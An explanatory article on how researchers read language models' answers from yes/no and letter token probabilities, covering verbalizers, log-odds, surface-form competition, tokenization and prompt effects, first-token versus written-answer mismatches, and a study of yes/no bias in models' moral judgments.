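# Eliciting language-model beliefs without fixed answer words

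## What does a model's probability for "yes" or "no" measure?

A language model is a computer program that computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next in a given text. To write, the program picks one entry, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Researchers also use these probabilities to measure how a model answers a question. They give it the question, compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and take the more probable word as the model's answer before it has written anything. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge often work this way, with letters in place of "yes" and "no". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *My Answer is C* that researchers have also used the multiple-choice format to study moral beliefs and opinions on public issues.

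A verbalizer is a word chosen to stand for an answer in such a measurement. Because a different pair of verbalizers can give a different result for the same question, researchers have looked for the model's answer in other places, such as its free text, patterns across many choices, or the numbers it computes before producing a word. The advantages and drawbacks of these methods depend on what the ordinary comparison of verbalizer probabilities measures.

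### From hidden states to probabilities

The entries in the vocabulary are tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Yes" is normally a single token, but a longer word may be split into several. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) gives the example of "terrible", which is split into "terri" and "ble". The model represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them using the surrounding text. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Qwen3-4B, a small model, has 36 layers.

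Only at the end does the model turn a hidden state into probabilities. It stores a vector w for every vocabulary entry and, as Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) set out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, scores an entry by the dot product of that vector with the hidden state h at the position to be filled. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives numbers that sum to one:

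p(v | x) = exp(wᵥ · h) / Z

Here x is the text so far and Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores over the whole vocabulary. Z cancels in the ratio of two words' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio for "yes" and "no" is (w_yes − w_no) · h. The comparison therefore depends only on the hidden state's component along one direction, w_yes − w_no. It misses any information about the answer that may lie along other directions or in earlier layers. A probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to predict something from hidden states, can be used to search for that information.

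An answer of several tokens needs one more step. The model gives a probability for the first token, then for the second given the first, and so on, and the probability of the whole is the product. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, which amounts to the same thing. For a continuation y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

S(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

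Suppose a model gives "terri" a probability of 0.05 and, after "terri", gives "ble" a probability of 0.90. The word "terrible" then has a probability of 0.045 and a score of about −3.10. Each further token can only lower the score, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares two common remedies: dividing the score by the number of characters, and subtracting the score the answer gets without the question. With either remedy, the result is no longer the probability that the model will produce those words. The first remedy is unnecessary for "yes" and "no" because each is one token, as *OLMES* (2024) notes for the question set BoolQ.

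### The answer score and δ

People can say yes in many ways, and even the bare word has variants. A measurement therefore often uses a set of verbalizers for each answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) gives a concrete case: for the answer "red" it adds up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space, which are four different tokens to the model. The general form, in the notation of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, is the answer score. If the verbalizers of answer a are v₁ to vₘ, then

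S(a | x) = log [ p(v₁ | x) + p(v₂ | x) + … + p(vₘ | x) ]

The projected answer distribution turns these scores back into probabilities that sum to one over the allowed answers a₁ to aₖ:

P(a | x) = exp S(a | x) / [ exp S(a₁ | x) + … + exp S(aₖ | x) ]

With only two answers, one number holds everything in that distribution. It is the log-odds,

δ = S(yes | x) − S(no | x)

A positive δ favours "yes", a negative one "no", and the projected probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−δ)).

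Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and "no" a probability of 0.30, and each answer has only that one verbalizer. Then δ = log 0.20 − log 0.30 = −0.41, and the projected distribution puts 40% on "yes" and 60% on "no", which looks like a mild leaning towards no. This result leaves out the other half of the model's probability for the next word. That half is spread over openings such as "It", "Probably" or "I", and some of those openings would have led to a yes. A model that gave "yes" 0.002 and "no" 0.003 would have the same δ, although it would hardly ever begin with either word.

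The amount of probability the projection discards varies from case to case. In the templated problems of *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow requests) put almost all their probability on the listed words. The raw total probability on the listed words shows how much was discarded, and a projected 40% is hard to interpret without it. Qian and colleagues use separate metrics for the correct option's probability among the options and its outright probability.

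Some methods add the probabilities of an answer's verbalizers. *Manual Verbalizer Enrichment for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Nguyen, Tomeh and colleagues, 2024) instead averages their raw scores before exponentiating, which has the effect of a geometric mean. The results differ greatly when one of the words is unlikely. If "yes" has probability 0.20 and "Yes" has probability 0.0002, the sum is 0.2002 and the geometric mean is about 0.006. Two papers may therefore report different quantities as the "probability of yes", even with the same model, question and words.

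### Where the practice comes from

The method began as a way to build classifiers from very little data. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) used masked language models, which can fill in a blank anywhere in a text. Their method pairs a pattern, which turns an input into a cloze (fill-in-the-blank) question, with what they call a verbalizer, which maps labels to words. For example, to predict how many stars a customer gave a restaurant, one pattern appends "All in all, it was ___." to the review, and the verbalizer maps one to five stars to "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". The method picks the label whose word scores highest. It also turns the scores into a distribution over the five labels, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020)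 describes this step as dividing the probability of one label's word by the sum for all the labels, which gives the projected answer distribution with one word per answer.

The gain in accuracy was considerable. With ten labelled reviews, conventional training reached 21.1% on the five-star task, close to chance, and the method of Schick and Schütze reached 52.9%. (It also drew on unlabelled reviews and on several patterns at once, so the words do not deserve all the credit.)

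Gao and colleagues then varied the words. They trained a model on 16 examples per class to tell positive from negative film reviews and kept the pattern fixed. "Great" and "terrible" gave 92.7% accuracy. "Cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still gave 91.5%, while "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative gave 83.2%. The models could learn from the training examples what each word stood for, which is why "cat" worked nearly as well as "great". Researchers who want to measure an existing model's beliefs use the same formula without this training, so they have to rely on the words' ordinary meanings, and the choice of words matters more.

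Software made the method routine. In *OpenPrompt*, a toolkit built by Ding, Hu and colleagues (2021), the user lists the words for each class; the sample code gives "good", "wonderful" and "great" for positive and only "bad" for negative. Current evaluations use three formats, which Qian and colleagues compare. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the answers with letters attached, and the model scores the letters. A hybrid format lists the answers without letters and scores their full text. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that the cloze format can conflate a phrase's likelihood as an answer with its likelihood as ordinary language.

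Fixed answers persist because a program can mechanically check a result chosen from a short list. Free-form answers are harder to check, a difficulty that *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the Key Problem. A model can express one idea in many different strings, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two strings mean the same thing are themselves language models.

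### Truth, output, projection and internal state

When interpreting δ, it is easy to confuse four things: the true answer to the question, the answer the model will give if allowed to write, the projected answer distribution, and whatever internal state produces both the written answer and that distribution. The four often agree, so confusing them does little harm on easy questions, but experiments have produced cases where each differs from the others.

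Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 64 problems of the form "is a + b greater than c + d?", had it fill in a short template of sums, and computed δ at every token before the final line, which gave the verdict. The model got 84.4% of the problems right. In every run in which δ had settled by the end, its sign matched the verdict the model then wrote, including eight runs in which that verdict was wrong. In this setting, δ predicted the model's verdict and gave no further information about the correct answer. The setting was as favourable as possible for that prediction, because the template forced a verdict of "yes" or "no" and the verbalizers matched the wording of the last line.

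Without such a template, a model's first-token probabilities can favor a different answer from the one it writes. Wang and colleagues asked six instruction-tuned models survey questions with lettered options. They compared the letter with the highest first-token probability with the option that a trained classifier assigned to the model's written reply. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Refusals to answer explained a good part of the disagreement, as did replies with a conversational opening such as "Sure". On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, the 7-billion version scored 41.0% when graded on its text and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities.

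Those models date from 2023, and the larger ones already did better, so the percentages are out of date, but the cause remains. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment that forced a newer model, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B, to start its solutions to school mathematics problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn. The most probable token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about three in ten million, yet the share of correct solutions was nearly the same for all 20. In the version without instruction tuning, the share did fall, from 70.0% to 55.3%. When a model works through a problem before it answers, the probability of its first token may therefore reveal almost nothing about its final answer.

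Evidence on internal states suggests a further gap, between the information in a model's hidden states and what its outputs show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, to three open models and collected up to 1,000 sampled answers to each. They then measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe on the hidden states did better than any of the three output-based scores they tried, with an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. However, their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, and they tested only three.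 The probe was also trained on answers marked as correct or incorrect, so its success shows that the information can be recovered from the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it.

That last distinction is why the word "belief" needs care. A workable definition is an internal state that both represents an answer and guides behaviour. Researchers disagree about what evidence would establish either property. δ alone establishes neither, because it depends only on the probabilities of certain words. Zhang and colleagues, who compute it as exactly as anyone, describe their measure as "not a verbalizer-free semantic belief".

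### What "without answer words" can mean

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's outputs or hidden states into a statement of its answer. A readout that does not depend on chosen words would not change when someone swapped "yes" for "correct", and it would take into account more of what the model was likely to write. Biderman and colleagues also point out that many commercial services do not disclose probabilities at all. For chat models such as GPT-5, *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, had to ask which of two options, labelled A and B, was more likely, which again relies on fixed answer words.

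"Without fixed answer words" can mean three separate things, and a method may achieve one and fail the others. In the plainest sense, it means that the method reads hidden states and never uses the probability of a word. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression of this kind on the hidden state at layer 21 of Qwen3-4B, and its readings correlated with δ at 0.955 on sums about odd and even numbers. The regression uses no word probabilities when it runs, but it was trained to predict δ, which is defined using "yes" and "no", so its training still depended on those words.

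A stricter requirement is that the input contain no answer words either. The probe of Gekhman and colleagues does not meet it, because it classifies a question together with a proposed answer, which has to be put into words. The strictest requirement is that nobody fix the answer categories beforehand, so that the method could find that a model treats a question as confused, or its answer as "partly". A probe trained to separate true from false cannot detect this, however few words it uses. Free text can express such answers, but someone must then decide which of the many things a model writes amount to the same answer, which is again the Key Problem of Biderman and colleagues.

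## How do the answer words themselves move the score?

A model's probabilities for all possible replies add up to one, so different strings that express the same answer, such as "yes" and "certainly", have to split that answer's probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, where a "surface form" is a particular string. The log-odds δ can also change for the same question depending on how common a word is, how many tokens it takes up, what text comes before it, and whether the model would begin a reply with it at all.

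### Synonyms divide one answer's probability

One example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The only sensible option on the list is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub", which is not on the list, so its probability does not count. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 rated "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

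The same effect can reverse a yes-or-no measurement. Take the invented model from before, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and "no" 0.30. Suppose that all its affirmative replies together, including "Probably", "It is" and "I think so", have a probability of 0.60, and all its negative replies 0.40. The two words alone gave δ = −0.41, or 40% for yes. The full sets give δ = log(0.60/0.40) = +0.41, or 60% for yes. The difference depends on how much of each answer's probability its word carries. "Yes" carries a third of the affirmative probability (s_yes = 1/3) and "no" carries three quarters of the negative (s_no = 3/4), and

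δ(two words) = δ(full sets) + log(s_yes / s_no)

The last term is log(4/9), or −0.81, which is twice the size of the full-set δ and has the opposite sign. If both words had the same share, the term would be zero and the two-word comparison would be exact, however small that share was. But if a model hedges its yeses and states its noes bluntly, the shares differ, and the two-word δ will make the model seem more negative than it is.

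Holtzman and colleagues isolated the effect of wording with COPA, a test in which a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second was therefore about 55 times less probable, although the two mean nearly the same thing. They then reversed the sentences so that each option came first and the model scored the same ending, "the bar closed". That ending scored about −12 after either option.

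This experiment shows that competition distorts scores, but it is less clear whether competition also lowers accuracy. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, turning the sentences around raised the accuracy of plain probability scoring in four, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can change the winner. Nobody can list every synonym of an answer, but the synonyms together cannot have more probability than the listed answers leave over. Let M be the total probability of the listed answers, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of the top two. Competition cannot change the winner if

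1 − M < p₁ − p₂

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, then even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. With just two answers, M is p₁ + p₂ and the condition reduces to p₁ > 0.5, so the winning word must have more than half of the model's total probability. The invented "no" has only 0.30 and does not meet this condition.

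The condition ensures that the winning answer stays the same, but the size of δ can still change. In the bath example, the measured δ is 0.45, but it could be anything from 0.20 to 0.62 depending on where the remaining tenth belongs. This matters little for a test score, but it matters a good deal when reporting how strongly a model favours an answer.

One remedy is to raise M, the total probability the model puts on the listed answers, for instance by showing them in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on six models of the GPT-3 generation. A lettered list of options, with one worked example, raised M to nearly 100% for all of them but did not always improve accuracy. On MMLU, the rank correlation between M and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for curie, a smaller GPT-3 trained only to predict text. When the researchers tested parts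 of the prompt separately, showing the options raised M the most, while showing the question raised accuracy the most. A high M therefore indicates that the model has picked up the expected format and rules out competition as a source of error, but the score can still be wrong for any other reason.

### Some words are likely whatever the question

Holtzman and colleagues also scored answers with the question removed, leaving only a short cue. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, this method was right 62.2% of the time for two sizes of GPT-3 and 37.8% for the other two. The figures add up to 100% because each model, without the question, picked the same word every time. Two models always picked the more common answer, and two the less common one. With the passage and question restored, plain probability scoring was right between 58.5% and 62.5% of the time, at most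 0.3 percentage points better than always giving the more common answer.

An answer prior of this kind adds a roughly constant amount to δ. If δ₀ is the log-odds without the question and e is the change from adding the question, then δ = δ₀ + e. If δ₀ is +1, for example, e must be below −1 for the measured answer to be "no". Replacing "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false" changes δ₀, which can flip the measured answer to questions near the boundary.

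Option letters have priors too. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured their effect in 41 models with downloadable weights, on 12 benchmarks, by taking the letter with the highest next-token probability. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared under each letter exactly once. If a model sticks to one option through all the rotations, its answers fall equally on all the letters. If it sticks to the letter A, they pile up there. From this follows an exact identity:

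unevenness of the chosen letters = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the rotation. The skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters, measured as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. On those questions, the model tended to choose the letters its prior favoured.

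A roughly constant δ₀ would produce this pattern because it would flip answers only on close questions. However, Ok and colleagues leave open whether a model's uncertainty causes the flips. Opinion surveys probably contain more close questions than knowledge tests, which would make their answers more likely to flip.

Larger models are less affected by which letter marks the correct answer, at least when they write their answer out. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) placed the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then B, C and D. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letters, in percentage points, for five of the paper's eight models.

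| Model | Answers directly | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues call models that reason at length "nearly immune". The table covers models without such reasoning, and their gaps could be much larger outside English. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions when told to think step by step. Li and colleagues recorded the letter each model wrote, not its probability, so a shift in δ too small to change the answer would not show up.

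Their design also cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option, because A always came first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system with the same ambiguity. The system chose D, which was also the last option, on 22 of 50 questions.

### Length, and the space before a letter

Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens can rank answers differently from averaging them. Say a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "absolutely" 0.10, and "not" 0.60 once it has written "absolutely". The sums are −1.61 for "yes" and −2.81 for "absolutely not", so δ is +1.20. The averages are −1.61 and −1.41, so δ is −0.20. The sum measures how probable the whole reply is, while the average measures how predictable its tokens are, so a reply with an unusual opening can still have a high average if its later tokens are predictable.

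The right quantity depends on the purpose. Holtzman and colleagues compared the two on the largest GPT-3. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy school science questions. They suggest that averaging sometimes helps because length stands in for rarity, since tokens are roughly equally common and a string of many tokens therefore tends to be rare.

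The scoring method can change a study's conclusion. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on web pages from individual people's search histories and tested whether its answers to a knowledge quiz then agreed more with each person's. With averaged scores, agreement rose by 5 percentage points. When they also subtracted the score each option got after a neutral cue, the change was −0.8 points and not statistically significant. They conclude that the apparent gain came from a preference for generic strings.

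The measured score can depend on how a single space is tokenized. Many evaluations end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probability of a letter. The space after the colon can be part of the prompt, or it can form a single token with the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Joining the space to the letter raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B on MMLU from 72.8% to 74.6%, and that of Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag by more than 11%. The choice of convention also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Tokenizers normally join the space to the letter, so that form is probably closer to the models' training data.

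A different tokenization fault would make δ exactly zero for every question. This would happen if "yes" and "no" began with the same token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar case with G-Eval, a prompt for rating texts, on Qwen3-4B. The prompt lacked a final space, so the first tokens of the five possible ratings had a total probability of about 0.00001. Putting a space in front of each rating raised the total to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical.

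### The words in front of the answer

δ depends on all the text up to the point where the researcher reads it, including any part of the reply that the researcher has supplied. A bare "yes" at the start of a reply and a "yes" at the end of "The correct answer is" therefore have different probabilities. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tried the second arrangement on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the letter after it.

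Adding an answer stem of about a dozen words raised MMLU accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.1% for Qwen-2-7B, but from 33.9% to 72.1% for Gemma-2-9B. A dozen words cannot give a model that much knowledge, so the lower Gemma figure must have reflected how the answer was read out. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, the stem lowered the older Gemma-7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%. Measuring after a stem also means scoring a reply that the model might never have begun that way.

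Examples in the prompt can also shift the score. Wang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 a sample question that ended "Answer: C", with placeholder text for the options. On the survey questions that followed, C had the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

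Answering by letter also requires a model to connect each letter with its option, a step that full answer texts do not need. Wigbels and colleagues found that their retrained models scored at chance when read by letter. On a control set with four options per question, the same models were right 70 to 72% of the time when read by option text, so reading only the letters would have missed what the models knew.

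### Replies that begin with something else

The disagreement Wang and colleagues found between first tokens and written answers on survey questions also appears on factual ones. On MMLU, the first-token choice differed from the written answer in 51.4% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.2% for the largest. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group, added Gemma-7B, for which the two differed in 56.8% of cases. Gemma-7B's accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first token and 50.8% when scored by written answer.

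Part of the cause was that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and Llama 2 began with a space. Reading Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second token instead of the first helped only slightly.

When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers also varied less than the first-token answers, but only in models where the two often disagreed. The researchers measured this variation in bits of entropy, where zero means the same answer every time. Gemma's first-token answers had an entropy of 0.87 bits and its written answers 0.56. For Mistral 7B, whose first token usually agreed with its text, both figures were 0.52.

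The opposite error is harder to notice, because the first token matches an answer word but means something else. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading counts as A. In a yes-or-no measurement, "No doubt about it" would count as a no.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but Guo and colleagues have since found a severe form of the mismatch in newer ones. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly if they were given only a short note about the passage. The model had to choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On Qwen3-4B, the most probable first token was nearly always a letter, because the model answered the quoted question before making the forecast. The median total probability of the five numbers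 was about 10⁻¹⁵.

Projection still turned those traces into a forecast. Guo and colleagues measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The average AUC over three Qwen3 models was 0.49, no better than guessing. When the reply began with the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about", AUC with the same five numbers rose to 0.62. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped the letters from appearing in these models, which suggests that the instruction caused them. Even with the stem, the forecasts were not accurate as probabilities, since their squared error was slightly larger than that of a constant guess of 50%.

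The log-odds between two answer words can still carry information when the model would almost never write either word. Guo and colleagues also examined a software library that prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability of "True". At that position the Qwen3 models were usually about to write a letter or a label, and "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million. The probability of "True" alone was no better than chance at picking out correct answers, with an AUC of 0.50 on MMLU and 0.47 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probability of "True" relative to "False" had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.86. Only a comparison with the intended target shows whether the log-odds are informative in a given case.

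The problem persisted in the largest models Guo and colleagues could test. All nine models given the forecasting prompt, up to Qwen3-32B, put less than half of their probability on the permitted numbers in the median case. Adding the stem raised all nine above half. Commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable remain untested.

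## How far do measured preferences shift?

On a knowledge test, a faulty readout lowers accuracy, so researchers can detect it. Nobody can mark answers about opinions and values right or wrong, so a researcher can only ask the same question in several ways and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, a model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models often break this rule on moral questions, answering "yes" to both or "no" to both far more often than people do.

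To find out why, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. Varying how much the models reasoned before answering gave 23 configurations, which were tested over 1.35 million trials in total. The dilemmas cover topics such as assisted dying, redistribution and sacrificing some people for others. Each offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for a greater good (the cost-benefit option) and keeping to the rule. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care, so the main results cover the other 18.

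### Verdict, word and position

Suppose a prompt ends "Do you approve? Answer only with yes or no", and the model answers "no". It may have done so because it rejects the proposal, favors the word "no", or favors the option printed last. Also asking "Do you oppose?" shows whether the answers are consistent, but if the model answers "no" again, the cause could be either the word or its position.

Huang separates the possible causes by varying them independently. The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one respect, such as the verb. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when "yes" endorses it, as in the "approve" question. Let p₋ be the same probability when "no" endorses it, as in the "oppose" question. Then

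z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The sum z estimates the stance, because a pull towards one word raises one probability and lowers the other. The difference b estimates that pull and is negative when the pull is towards "no". Both z and b range from −1 to +1.

If p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.9, the stance is 0.2, slightly in favour of the cost-benefit course, and the bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". A researcher who asked only the "approve" question would report 30% support, and one who asked only the "oppose" question would report 90%. The model answers "yes" to the "approve" question 30% of the time and to the "oppose" question 10% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the stance, 0.2, not the bias.

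Averaging the two questions removes the bias from the estimate, but a large bias still limits how strong a stance the estimate can show. Since both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of z and b cannot add up to more than 1. If b is −0.9, the measured stance can be at most 0.1 in either direction, even if the model firmly favours one course when asked another way.

Huang estimated the probabilities from how often models gave each answer over repeated runs. In two models with downloadable weights, these frequencies closely followed the next-token probabilities, so the results are also relevant to δ.

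### A rating scale as the reference

A bias in yes/no answers is easier to interpret next to a measurement that uses neither word. Huang therefore asked the models to rate how acceptable each course was, for example from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). There were 24 versions, which combined two numerical ranges, both directions of the scale, three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should") and the two courses. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reference stance is

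θ = average rating of the cost-benefit course − average rating of the alternative

If the two courses average 0.7 and 0.4, θ is +0.3. Each rating came from a separate request, so a model could not make its ratings agree by looking back at earlier ones.

The ratings were fairly consistent. For each configuration, the spread of θ across equivalent versions was between 0.10 and 0.21, while the stances ranged over most of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, for instance, went from −0.95 on one dilemma to +0.67 on another. Random variation between runs typically accounted for about a tenth of the variance across versions, so repeating one version many times would not have removed the rest.

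Ratings can also be biased, and someone still has to choose what the ends of the scale mean. Huang argues for using ratings as a reference because changing the form of a rating moved the result much less than changing the form of a yes/no question could.

### A pull towards "no" and a pull towards affirming

To separate the word from its position, Huang asked every "approve" and "oppose" question both with "yes or no" and with "no or yes". Let d₁ be the bias b when "yes" comes first and d₂ the bias when "no" comes first. Then

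d₁ = ½(d₁ + d₂) + ½(d₁ − d₂)

The first part is the word term, which remains when the order changes. The second is the position term, which changes sign.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast, d₁ = −0.91. The word term was −0.70 and the position term −0.21, so the model favoured the word "no" and also whichever option came last. These preferences add together in "yes or no" but partly cancel in "no or yes", where the contrast shrinks to −0.49. The limit on z and b means that the stance measured with "yes" first could average at most 0.09 in size over the dilemmas, although the same model's ratings showed strong leanings.

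These figures for Sonnet 4.5 come from only 42.6% of the planned sets of matched questions, because the program that read the answers could not classify enough of the others. If the missing answers differed systematically from the ones used, the true values could be quite different.

The word term has another ambiguity, since "no" is both a word and a negative verdict. Huang separated the two by asking for letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and independently varied the letters' meanings, their printed order and the verb, giving eight combinations. Huang calls the average preference for the affirmative verdict across all eight verdict attachment.

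For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so the model had no general aversion to affirming things. But answering with letters introduced a bias of about 0.40 towards B on the 11 dilemmas with enough readable answers.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. Its yes/no contrast was −0.08 and its word term −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero, so flipping the question would have revealed little bias. When it answered with letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58), the largest of any configuration. This means it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, averaged over questions across which any real preference for one course should have cancelled out.

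Balancing words and order cannot isolate this pull towards affirming, because the affirmative verdict in a yes/no question is always the word "yes", whatever the question's verb and printed order. The word term therefore measures the combined effect of the verdict and the word. A pull towards affirming and an aversion to the word "yes" could cancel out and leave a word term near zero. With letters, A can mean "yes" in half the questions and "no" in the other half, so the verdict's effect can be measured separately from the letter's. Huang does not establish that such a cancellation occurs in Luna, and the letter format may itself encourage affirmative answers.

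The table compares the yes/no contrast with verdict attachment, measured with A and B, for several configurations.

| Configuration | Yes/no contrast | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | +0.42 |
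| GPT-5.6-Luna, high reasoning | −0.09 | +0.22 |

Luna's attachment also appeared with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus. It ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across five pairs and three levels of reasoning, and was distinguishable from zero in all fifteen combinations.

### Are "approve" and "oppose" really opposites?

Two "no" answers need not be a contradiction, because a person with no opinion can truthfully say that he neither approves nor opposes. If Sonnet 4.5 had answered "no" twice for this reason, it should also have given the negative verdict to both questions when it answered by letter. Its verdict attachment near zero shows that it did not, which suggests that the word "no" was responsible. That figure comes from a small number of dilemmas, which makes the argument less secure.

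Luna's results depended heavily on the wording of the opposite question. In a further experiment, Huang replaced the "approve" and "oppose" pair with two full questions, one proposing each course, so that "yes" endorsed a different course each time. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with A and B, and from +0.39 to +0.13 and +0.38 to +0.07 with the other two label pairs tested. None of the new values was distinguishable from zero. A pull towards the word "no" also appeared, with the word term going from −0.03 to −0.29.

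The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to questions with "approve" and "oppose", and is not a general measure of the model's readiness to affirm. Sonnet 4.5's tendency towards "no" held up better. Under the new wording, its contrast went from −0.91 to −0.96 and its word term from −0.70 to −0.85.

The number of trials also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Repeating a question gives little evidence of how a model would answer a different dilemma, and there were only 18 dilemmas. Huang's main text reports at least one measurable bias in all 23 configurations. A stricter analysis in the supplement, which corrects for the number of comparisons and ignores effects of 0.05 or less, finds such a bias in 20. The dilemmas are also well known, so they may have appeared in the models' training data.

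### Biases show most on close questions

A model can have the same underlying bias and show much more of it on one set of questions than on another. Huang describes this with two numbers for each configuration, fitted to its answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The offset m states how far the form of the question shifts the answer, in units of the rating scale. The width s states how gradually the answer changes from one side to the other as the stance changes. In log-odds, the form adds or subtracts the constant m/s, just as an answer prior adds a constant to δ.

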